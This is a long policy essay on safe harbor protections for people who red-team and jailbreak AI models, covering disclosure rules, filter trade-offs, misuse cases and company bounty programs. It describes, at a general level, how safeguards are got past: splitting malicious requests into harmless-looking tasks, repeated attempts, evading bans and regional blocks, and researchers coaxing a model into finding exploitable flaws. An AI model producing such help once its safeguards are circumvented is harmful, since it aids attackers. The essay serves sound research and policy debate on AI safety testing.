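A university knows its staff far better than an AI company does, and could vet them at little cost to the company. But a company could choose only a few friendly partners and leave out its critics. To prevent this, the paper recommends that companies choose partners with help from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that shares computing power and other resources with researchers. NAIRR was a reasonable choice because it already worked with AI developers and non-profits,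 although some of the companies it would supervise were also donating credits to it.

The second design is for companies that refuse to share control over access. These companies would publish their criteria, answer applications within a set time and give reasons for their decisions. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Outsiders could then see how a company treated researchers and complain publicly if the treatment was unfair.

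An appendix to the paper combines the two. Before starting, a researcher fills in a form with her name, API key, institution and timeline, and lists the sensitive topics she expects to ask about. If the company's systems later flag her account, staff look for her form and can suspend the account if they don't find one. Otherwise, they check whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the flagged prompts match her stated plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without warning the company.

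A company that still had concerns could suspend the researcher, but it would have to contact her institution or supervisor and explain why. She could then appeal, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that a decision within about 30 days would be fair. If the reviewer remained unsure, the company could ask her department whether it supported the work. Longpre and colleagues expect this would rule out the vast majority of malicious actors.

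The check on institutions would also exclude some of the people the proposal was meant to help. Southen, an artist, would probably fail it, as would a retired engineer or a teenager who stumbled on a serious flaw. The Knight Institute had avoided credentials for this reason, and Longpre and colleagues cite its argument that a safe harbor should depend on conditions of access, not on who the person is. Their legal safe harbor follows that principle, but their sketch of the technical one doesn't. Non-profits could sponsor some outsiders, and the paper names the research groups EleutherAI and Masakhane as possible partners, but an independent tester would still have to find a sponsor before testing.

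### What the researcher owes in return

Researchers would have to keep to certain rules to qualify for either protection. Longpre and colleagues take most of these from security research, and a company could add its own:

- Test only the systems that the company has listed as in scope.
- Report any flaw promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days from the report. Details stay confidential for longer if releasing them would break the law.
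- Do not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users.
- Do not intentionally access, change or use other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

In 2024, some researchers did not know whether they had to warn a company before publishing. A fixed reporting period would settle this and give the company time to repair the flaw without letting it suppress the finding. The Hacking Policy Council had argued in December 2023 that cybersecurity norms on giving companies time before disclosure should eventually also apply to reports about AI behaviour.

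The rule about deleting data could cause trouble because a researcher who deletes every copy of a leaked document also deletes her best proof that the leak happened. She would be wise to describe the document in detail in her report before deleting it.

### One study under both protections

Suppose Dana, a doctoral student, wants to know whether a hosted chatbot complies with requests for scam emails more often in Tagalog and Vietnamese than in English. She plans to send 1,000 requests in each language, all of which violate its usage policy.

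Dana fills in the form in February. She names her university and supervisor, gives her API key, lists fraud as her sensitive topic, and says she will run the tests in March. Without the form, her 3,000 requests would look like the work of a criminal preparing a campaign.

On the second day, the company's software flags her account. Under the ordinary rules, she might get an email citing fraud and lose her access. Under the technical safe harbor, an employee finds her form, sees that her prompts match it and leaves the account open. The legal safe harbor doesn't help her at this stage because nobody is thinking of suing her.

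Suppose Dana asks, out of curiosity, for a program that steals passwords. She didn't list malware on her form, so the company can reasonably suspend her. She can appeal, and her supervisor may persuade the reviewer that it was a side question. If the appeal takes the full 30 days, she will miss the rest of her March schedule even if she wins.

In the last week, one answer includes part of what looks like another customer's private message. Dana has to stop, report the leak and delete her copies. The legal safe harbor starts to matter here because she has received someone else's data. The company has already agreed that her access was authorized if she follows the rules, but she loses that protection if she repeats the prompt twenty times to collect more messages.

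Dana reports the main finding on 1 June. The chatbot wrote the scam emails far more often in Tagalog than in English. The company thanks her and asks her not to publish, because it is about to launch in the Philippines. Under the usual 90-day period, she can publish from 30 August. The legal promise means the company should not threaten to sue her for breach of contract, and the technical promise means it should not close her account because a newspaper reported her findings.

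A bank named in the sample emails then accuses her of damaging its brand. The bank never promised her anything. The chatbot's developer should confirm that she acted in good faith, but she or her university will have to pay the lawyers.

The technical safe harbor helps Dana more from day to day than the legal one, because a suspension is much more likely than a lawsuit. But if she or her university was worried about a lawsuit, she might never have started without the legal one.

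### Limits the proposers admit

Longpre and colleagues present both commitments as voluntary, so a company can decline them. A company that accepted them could presumably also withdraw them later, as it can change its other policies. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues defend the voluntary approach in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, a statement by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, one of whose members helped write the letter. They hope that handling reports would teach companies how to turn them into fixes, and that deeper change could follow. That may be true of companies that want to learn, but it does little to protect researchers from those that don't.

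A company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't protect anyone from prosecution. Many CFAA violations can be crimes, as can wilful violations of Section 1201 for commercial gain. In some places it is also a crime to knowingly generate certain images, whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidelines for such testing and, where appropriate, to create their own safe harbors. They think a guarantee against prosecution might need a statute, though a policy statement like the Justice Department's in 2022 would also help.

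"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes commitments written for American law and leaves other countries to future work. It also notes that AI companies might come to adjust their policies by location, as social media companies already adjust their algorithms. Two members of one research team could then have different protection because they live in different countries.

Companies would also worry about their own secrets. Disclosure policies often forbid researchers to publish confidential information, but ensuring compliance gets harder as more researchers get access. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't resolve it. They also say their proposal needs a fuller answer to its critics and more evidence about its effects, including on the objection that people who misuse models would claim the protection.

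### How the companies responded

OpenAI made the clearest concession. In late January 2024, before the letter was public, it widened its existing safe harbor for security research after reading an early draft of the proposal, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged the new clause the closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies they compared, but they could not tell exactly which activities it protected; the word "academic", for example, might exclude artists or journalists. They also emailed OpenAI about research exemptions to its usage policy and got no answer.

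The paper's other exception, Cohere, already allowed adversarial attacks and "intentional stress testing" of its API. Testers had to report any forbidden output immediately and use it only to document the result responsibly. Cohere made no explicit promise not to sue, so a tester had permission but no legal safe harbor.

OpenAI and Google had no immediate comment on the letter when Computerworld asked, according to Mearian. Kapoor told VentureBeat that most of the companies his team had contacted were willing to talk but had "just been looking at the proposal", and that he knew of no firm commitments. He took OpenAI's change as a sign that companies might go "some of the way with us". That was a fair reading, but the change was the only concession so far, and OpenAI had made it in response to private comments on a draft, not to the letter.

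By June, Klyman and two co-authors were less hopeful. They wrote that some companies supported the idea, but that many legal teams did not want to take the risk when no law required it, and that multiple companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. They did not name these companies, and they were trying to persuade Congress to act, so they had a reason to stress the refusals. But the public record was consistent with their account. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and almost a year later, according to the memo, few had done so.

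Klyman and colleagues therefore asked Congress to write a safe harbor for AI research into law. The senators' pending bill, which borrowed the Knight Institute's draft, covered social media but probably left out services such as OpenAI's API. In February 2025, almost a year after the letter, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues still wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that few companies let outside experts test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws in their products.

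## Can a company protect researchers without protecting misusers?

Besides their lawyers' caution, companies had reason to hesitate over the 2024 proposals because, like Facebook in 2018, they can't easily tell good-faith uses from bad-faith ones. Some of the people AI developers worry about want to build weapons.

The objection is an argument in four steps:

1. A researcher testing a safeguard and a misuser trying to defeat it may send a model the same words.
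2. A company's filters work on the words.
3. Anyone can claim to be a researcher.
4. So if a company exempts research from its penalties, misusers will claim the exemption, and its measures against misuse will get weaker.

Misusers do use channels meant for researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that this person had broken into and extorted. The extortionist also seems to have read other people's bounty submissions to plan attacks.

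Claude refused nine in ten of one Iranian operator's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards did worse once the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Filters check only text, but the company's investigators can still connect such tasks by looking at an account's whole history, where its traffic comes from and which institutions its documents mention.

Account bans matter because repeated attempts make a jailbreak more likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a filter, a user banned after ten attempts has about a 1% chance of success, while a user who can make 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance. A company that promises to keep researchers' accounts open loses some of this protection against misusers if it can't tell who the researchers are.

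Some exemptions for researchers weaken a company's protection against misuse more than others. Switching off the filter for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be reckless. Promising not to sue weakens protection far less, since a criminal has little reason to fear a lawsuit for breach of contract. Keeping a flagged account open falls in between, because the filter still runs but the user gets more attempts. The model wording behind the 2024 letter covers lawsuits and accounts, and it doesn't require a company to loosen any filter.

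### Who ends up among the flagged accounts

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 ordinary users, 300 researchers testing its safeguards and 100 misusers. The researchers send much the same requests as the misusers, so a filter flags both groups at the same rate. The table shows one month under each of two filters. The moderate filter flags 90% of researchers and misusers and 0.1% of ordinary users, while the strict filter flags 99% of researchers and misusers and 1% of ordinary users.

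| Group (invented numbers) | Accounts | Flagged by the moderate filter | Flagged by the strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Researchers | 300 | 270 | 297 |
| Misusers | 100 | 90 | 99 |
| All flagged accounts | | 1,360 | 10,396 |
| Misusers' share of flagged accounts | | 6.6% | 1.0% |

Banning everyone the moderate filter flagged would stop 90 misusers but also ban 1,270 other people. Most of them would be ordinary users, because there are so many ordinary users that wrongly flagging even one in a thousand adds up. The strict filter catches nine more misusers but flags nearly eight times as many accounts. At ten minutes per account, checking them would take an employee more than 1,700 hours a month, up from about 230.

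Better engineering can keep filters from flagging ordinary users, but it can't do much for researchers, because any filter that uses only the text will flag them as often as it flags misusers.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, fits this pattern. At launch, a filter sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic retrained the filter in August, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change mainly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, along with doctors and nurses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained little.

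Real figures for the table would be hard to get. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a count of bans does not show how many misusers the filters missed or how many of the banned users were researchers.

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that people flagged by the moderate filter can appeal, and that all 90 flagged misusers pretend to be researchers. If the company restores everyone who claims to be a researcher, its bans achieve nothing. Suppose instead that it checks each claim against a research plan filed in advance and a named institution, and that it accepts 80% of the real researchers and 10% of the misusers. It then restores 216 researchers and 9 misusers.

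Real researchers hold 96% of the restored accounts, but the appeals have also raised the number of misusers with open accounts from the 10 that the filter missed to 19. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what the nine additional misusers can do with their accounts. If they want to write scam emails, they could have used another service, so the company should probably accept the trade. If they want help with a pathogen, even one restored account may be too many.

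### Judging conduct afterwards

Longpre and colleagues answer the objection by noting that a safe harbor protects only researchers who follow its rules, and a reviewer or a court can check afterward whether they did. Someone who claimed to be a researcher and then sold the results would fail the check. They cite the Knight First Amendment Institute's argument that such a safe harbor would help misusers no more than having no safe harbor. They also warn that the current rules discourage careful people from studying flaws that malicious people are already exploiting.

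This is a good reply because a researcher and a misuser behave differently even when their prompts match. The researcher stops once she has shown the flaw, reports it and does not use what she obtained. To tell the two apart, the reviewer has to look at everything the person did. The extortionist who collected bounties had presumably filed proper reports, so a reviewer who read only those would have mistaken the extortionist for a legitimate researcher.

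The reply is more convincing for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court judges conduct afterwards, while a company has to decide right away whether to keep a suspicious account open.

That delay matters most when the harm cannot be undone, because withdrawing protection from someone who has already used an answer to make a weapon achieves very little. For the most dangerous subjects, a company should review exemptions in advance, and it can fairly refuse to protect testers who did not ask first. It can still leave its filters on for approved testers, since a researcher can't test whether a filter fails unless it is running.

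Anonymity causes a different problem, since a company can't hold someone to account without knowing who they are. The Iranian operator worked through free accounts in 16 separate one-person organisations. Some misusers also reach models through services that keep no record of their prompts, so there is nothing to review. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks.

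Honest testers also have reasons to hide their names, such as fear of the company. They could ask a university or non-profit that knows them to vouch for them. A company can still accept anonymous reports even if it won't protect anonymous accounts.

### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

The third difficulty is unclear intent. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which practicing scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic did not claim they intended harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could endanger them, but it banned their accounts. Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might be cause for concern, according to Scripps News.

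The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more harmful, though such work can also help people develop vaccines. Anthropic's investigators noticed that the work was to take place at a military research institute. They traced the request to a platform that gave covert access to American models to scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve.

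Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Asking the scientists might not settle the question. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons program whose thousands of researchers mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

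Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read Anthropic's report before publication, told Volz that the cases showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic's evidence does not support a claim that strong. Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable in biology, and some companies now run programs for vetted users.

A safe harbor for red-teaming would not have covered any of the five cases. The scientists were using Claude as a tool, they got around Anthropic's regional blocks, and they were not looking for flaws to report. An advantage of rules about conduct is that a company can refuse protection on those grounds without learning what the scientists intended.

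A virologist testing Claude's biology safeguards under her own name, from a country Anthropic serves, would be a harder case. She might follow every rule and still work in a laboratory that could misuse the answers. Anthropic would have to weigh the risk of missing a weapons program against the risk of wrongly banning a scientist. If, for illustration, the first mistake were 10,000 times as bad as the second, a ban would make sense whenever the chance of a weapons program was above roughly 1 in 10,000. If missing a misuser were only twice as bad as banning a researcher, as might be true of someone generating copies of film stills, the company would need to be more than one-third sure, so a quick ban would be much harder to defend.

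This calculation assumes that a ban works. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks, and changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. If a ban removes only a tenth of the danger, the company needs about ten times as much suspicion to justify it.

### The Fable 5 export order

A tester's report can also have consequences that neither the tester nor the company wants. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5, which had heavy filters and went to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality,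 so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the flaw with the White House by phone. In *Fix this code*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first contacted Anthropic.

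Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the flaws minor and already known, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

Before the order, Anthropic had asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, to read the Amazon report. She founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. In her view, they had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, which involves finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. She thought that removing this ability would make the model worse for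 defenders.

Later tests supported Moussouris's assessment of the danger. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including a downloadable one, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Whether the finding was a jailbreak is more debatable. Fable 5 had refused to look for the flaws and then found them when the researchers changed their approach, which fits the usual meaning of a jailbreak even if the result was harmless. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the finding minor, and it chose Moussouris as its reviewer. However, she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

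Two days after the order, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. They also wanted "an open, scientific and transparent process" for future risk assessments. About 100 people had signed by the time Kahn wrote on 15 June. The signatories argued that the models were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so they could comment on what such models do in general but not on what this one had done.

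Politics may have played a part. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her might have increased tensions with the White House. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but such stories were harder to dismiss because the government did not publish its reasoning.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which is much of the downside Moussouris had predicted.

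### Deciding whether to report a flaw

Amazon is not a typical outsider, because it sells access to Claude through its cloud business and its chief executive can reach the White House by phone. A doctoral student who found the same flaw would probably have received only a polite reply. Still, the episode gives anyone with a finding some reason to consider where it might end up.

Neither of the protections proposed in 2024 would have helped here, because they bind only the company and it was the government that acted. A researcher abroad who reported a flaw in Fable 5 on 11 June could have done everything right and still lost access to the model the next day, along with the defenders who were using it to fix software. Some people may keep small findings to themselves if they expect a reaction on that scale. Companies may also become warier of inviting outsiders to look for flaws.

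Export controls have applied to security researchers before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries, added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris spent years in the expert group that eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

Anyone reporting to Anthropic should now assume that officials may read the report, because the company has promised to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks. A careful reporter would explain what the technique did not achieve, how many attempts it took, and whether other models give the same answers. Amazon's finding looked much less alarming after Anthropic made that last comparison, but by then the models were already offline.

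Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale sums scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, the total is zero regardless of the other scores. If Anthropic described Amazon's finding accurately, it would probably have scored zero. The zero rule is sensible, though Anthropic, the scale's main author, had just lost an argument about severity. Governments would have more reason to trust the ratings if someone other than the developer assigned them.

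### Publishing or keeping quiet

A researcher can also raise the official severity of her finding by publishing it, because the severity scale gives a technique the maximum score for discoverability if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

In ordinary software security, there is a strong case for eventually publishing findings. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. Publication also lets other developers check for the same weakness. Work shared only among close contacts is harder to reproduce, as Longpre and colleagues warned, and the most sensitive findings reach the public late.

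The customary 90-day disclosure deadline suits software bugs better than jailbreaks. A software company can usually fix a bug within that time, and publication then does limited harm. Anthropic concedes that software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and thinks making any model immune is probably impossible. If a jailbreak has no fix by day 90, publishing the full method gives misusers a working attack. The problem is worse for downloadable models, since a developer can't recall the copies people already have.

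Secrecy did damage in the Fable 5 affair, though. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, so almost nobody could check whether the order made sense. Outsiders also cannot judge whether Anthropic was right to ban the scientists in the biology cases, because it did not name the institutions or countries and withheld most of the technical details, for decent reasons.

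For many findings, a researcher can publish how often the safeguard failed, on which models and with what kind of harm, and give the working prompts only to the developers and an independent reviewer. The public can then judge how serious the flaw is without misusers getting the prompts. Sometimes the finding reveals the method. If a chatbot writes scam emails more readily in Tagalog than in English, a criminal needs only that fact to exploit the flaw. Even then, silence after the reporting period would leave Tagalog speakers unaware of a risk they could guard against. The case for keeping quiet is much stronger for biological weapons, because ordinary people can do little to protect themselves even if warned.

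A developer shouldn't make this choice alone, because it can always describe an embarrassing finding as dangerous. Anthropic set a useful precedent by publishing the hidden instructions it gives Claude and saying it does not try to stop people from extracting them. Other developers could easily have called that information sensitive.

### Do strict filters send researchers elsewhere?

Critics often say strict safeguards push honest people toward downloadable models and leave attackers unaffected. Matt Brown, who turned to GLM 5.3, is one example, but he, like log4j, was using a model as a tool, and a local model can be a fair replacement for that kind of work. Techzine makes a similar point about the Fable 5 order, which did not cover downloadable models or Chinese alternatives.

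There is little evidence that researchers have moved to other models in large numbers. Llama 2 drew many red-teamers in early 2024, but so did OpenAI's hosted models, despite the risk of a ban. Strict enforcement is more likely to narrow or end a study of a hosted chatbot's own safeguards than to move it to another model.

Misusers do seem to turn to other models. The chikungunya platform switched to more permissive ones after its ban. Another of Anthropic's cases involved a surveillance system in Mali. A consultant had designed it with Claude's help, but it ran entirely on local models, so closing his account did not stop it. A company gains most from strict filters when its model can do something that no downloadable model can. Where an open model is just as good, a strict filter mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. Defenders lose more than attackers in that situation, as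 the security executive Edgard Capdevielle told SC Media during the Fable 5 ban.

### What developers, researchers and governments get right

A prompt does not reveal its author's purpose, so developers are right to want to know more about people who ask for help with viruses before giving it. But this argument does not apply to every rule in a usage policy. Testing a chatbot for racial bias or an image generator for plagiarism gives misusers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere, so a company can't justify banning such testers by pointing to the risk of biological weapons.

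Researchers are right that most of the protection they ask for would not require companies to change their filters. Their weakest claim is that judging conduct afterwards is enough, because that comes too late to prevent irreversible harm and does little against people who hide their identity. Their case is stronger on the subjects where most red-teaming happens, and there companies should have to explain why a promise not to sue would help a criminal.

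Governments are right that a company should not be the only judge of how dangerous its own product is. An official who hears that testers got past a new model's safeguards within days of its release can't just take the developer's word that the flaw is trivial. Even Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that sets out a fair, transparent process grounded in technical facts. In June 2026 the government had that concern but no such process. It should at least have tried the same test on other models before acting.

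## What companies' own safe harbor clauses promise

Despite worries about misuse, several AI developers have published safe harbor clauses, usually in their rules for reporting security flaws. Most of these clauses cover security flaws but not jailbreaks, as was also the case in early 2024.

### How a clause works in law

A full clause, like the model wording from 2024, authorizes the testing, waives any terms that would forbid it and commits the company not to sue. HackerOne points out that a company that authorized the access may not have to report it as a data breach under some privacy laws. That could persuade a reluctant legal department, but users whose messages a tester saw might then never hear about it.

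GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a more generous clause than most AI developers. It promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bug bounty policy. If a report affects another company, GitHub shares the substance of the report only after that company commits not to take legal action against the tester. It shares the tester's name only with her written permission.

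If a company broke its safe harbor promise and sued a tester, the tester would use the clause as a defence. Even without a contract between them, American courts can enforce a clear promise that someone reasonably relied on. Vague or incomplete wording weakens that defence.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, promises that Anthropic will not take legal action over qualifying research, but it does not authorize the testing or waive any terms. It also requires testers to comply with all applicable laws, so Anthropic could argue that a tester who violated the CFAA broke this condition and lost the policy's protection. A court would probably resist this reading because it would make the promise nearly useless. A sentence authorizing the testing would have removed the doubt.

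Anthropic can change the policy at any time by publishing a new version. Flaws that testers have already reported stay under the "then-current" policy, which most naturally means the one in force when they reported. A tester who is midway through her work when the policy changes has no such assurance, though she could argue that she relied on the old promise for the tests she had already run. HackerOne advises companies not to make protection depend on terms that a tester accepts when she submits a report, because this leaves it unclear whether her earlier work is protected.

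A company can also dispute a tester's good faith. Anthropic's promise applies only if, "in our sole determination", the tester made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The 2024 safe harbor proposal criticizes this kind of wording more than anything else. However, Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow the rules. California law, which governs Anthropic's consumer terms, also generally requires a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. A tester who lost protection unfairly could argue that Anthropic had breached this duty, but she would have to do so in court.

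HackerOne recommends that neither the company nor the tester decide alone, and that they look to best practices and standards if they cannot agree. This approach suits software security better than AI red-teaming, where people still disagree about basic questions such as how long to keep a jailbreak secret.

### Whose promises cover jailbreaks

OpenAI makes the broadest promise of the six large developers compared here. It promises legal protection for research on "model issues" that follows its policy and gives testers a separate form for reporting them, although its security bounty rules, as of November 2025, exclude jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations from rewards. In early 2024 its wording referred to "academic" safety research, which left artists and journalists unsure whether they were covered. The promise on model issues is not limited to academic research.

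OpenAI could still argue that its safe harbor excludes jailbreaks, because its rules tell testers to "test only in-scope systems" and call the content of a model's answers "strictly out of scope". That argument would be weak, since it would leave the promise about model issues with almost nothing to protect. The rules also take precedence over OpenAI's other agreements if they conflict, which should override the ban on bypassing safeguards in its terms of use.

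Anthropic excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its disclosure policy. It welcomes jailbreak reports by email and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, but it makes no legal promise to the sender. The May 2026 rules for its public bounty program make the same distinction between security flaws and model behavior.

As of February 2026, xAI's security page gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks but contains no promise not to sue. People take part in the company's bounty program at their own risk. If xAI broke the program's terms, a tester entitled to damages could recover at most $200.

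Companies may also leave reports sent to their email address unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, sent xAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon and got only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from answering, since a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. That is possible, but a small safety team would also explain the lack of replies.

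Google, Meta and xAI all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives one reason. Staff who can't reproduce a reported problem can't tell whether the report is wrong or the problem appears only about once in a hundred attempts. They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare.

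Google's difficulty is real, but a bounty program can reduce it by requiring attacks to meet a minimum success rate. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a separate bounty for safety problems that accepts certain attacks on AI agents only if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that works half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But a failure too rare to qualify can still affect many people if millions use the product.

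In December 2024, Microsoft's AI bounty program covered its Copilot assistant and offered rewards from $4,000 to $30,000. The program was subject to a separate safe harbor policy.

The table compares the six companies. A dash means that the rules described above leave the point open.

| Developer and date of rules | What the program covers | Jailbreak research | Who judges good faith | When testers may publish | Promise to protect accounts |
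|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Security flaws in listed systems | No reward, but a legal safe harbor | No judge named in the rules of engagement | When OpenAI authorizes it, with a target of 90 days | None among its listed commitments |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Technical flaws in its internet-facing systems | Excluded | Anthropic alone | After written notice from Anthropic, with no deadline | None |
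| Google, February 2025 | AI products, with some research excluded | Excluded | — | — | — |
| Meta, August 2026, per Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Conventional security flaws | Excluded | Meta alone, as of early 2024 | — | — |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Copilot | — | — | — | — |
| xAI, February 2026 | Product security flaws | Reports by email, with no safe harbor | No safe harbor to apply | No rule on its security page | None |

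OpenAI's promise protects a tester's legal position more than her account. OpenAI commits to provide the safe harbor, cooperate on reports, fix confirmed flaws and give credit, but it does not list keeping her account open. Even if the policy overrides the ban on jailbreaks, OpenAI could still close an account it considered a risk. Anthropic's promise covers only legal action.

OpenAI "aims" to authorize publication within 90 days but does not promise to. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But testers must wait for its written notice before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for that notice. Anthropic does promise never to stop testers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The policy doesn't require people who jailbreak Claude outside its terms to keep their findings confidential, but it gives them no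 safe harbor.

A fixed jailbreak may also leave little public record. Security teams track software flaws by their CVE numbers, which identify entries in a shared public catalogue, but OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers excludes jailbreaks and other model safety issues.

### Paid programs for safety flaws

OpenAI's safety bounty pays for some findings that a security bounty would not cover. Examples include attacks in which text on a web page causes someone's AI agent to leak data, and model answers that reveal proprietary information related to the model's reasoning. The bounty also covers ways to evade account bans and get around controls on automated use. In the announcement, OpenAI makes no promise about lawsuits against testers or action on their accounts, so a tester who plans to evade a ban on her own account should get written permission first.

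Jailbreaks are outside this public program too. OpenAI considers rewards case by case for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, but getting a model to be rude does not qualify. For some serious harms, such as biological threats, it runs private bounty campaigns that researchers can apply to join.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers to many different prompts. An earlier invitation-only program, announced in 2024, paid up to $15,000. The current program accepts applications at any time and focuses on the filters that block detailed help with biological weapons.

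Successful applicants join through HackerOne, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and receive a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic gives them free access to a test version of its most advanced public model, with the same filters. The full reward requires a technique that extracts detailed and accurate answers across the set. Anthropic grades the answers with its own rubric.

Participants in Anthropic's program may say that it exists and that they take part. Without permission, they may not disclose any jailbreak, even a fixed one, or details of the filters or models they tested. OpenAI's NDA for its biology program covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

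Joining the program gives a tester little protection outside it. Anthropic limits use of the test version to authorized red-teaming. A participant who studies racial bias through her ordinary Claude account has no more protection than any other customer. The NDA may even leave her worse off. If she later publishes a jailbreak she found independently, Anthropic might ask whether it came from the program, whose jailbreaks she has agreed not to release.

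Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize both companies' NDAs for indefinitely keeping findings from governments and other developers. For instance, it is unclear whether a participant may warn a rival company if her jailbreak also works on its model. The two propose keeping harmful outputs and full prompts secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want companies to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

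Barton-Cooper and Gleave could both benefit from easier terms, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Still, the wording they quote from Anthropic's program is public and supports their main complaint. Secrecy is hard to justify for a general description of a problem Anthropic has already fixed.

Anthropic has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks involving biological threats, so the claim that people outside the bounty programs have nowhere to report a jailbreak that yields help with such weapons goes too far. But someone who submits the form would still want some assurance about what happens to her account.

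Anthropic has offered looser terms for cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reported that, after the US government lifted its order against Claude Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, the company said it would open a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in that model. The program doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

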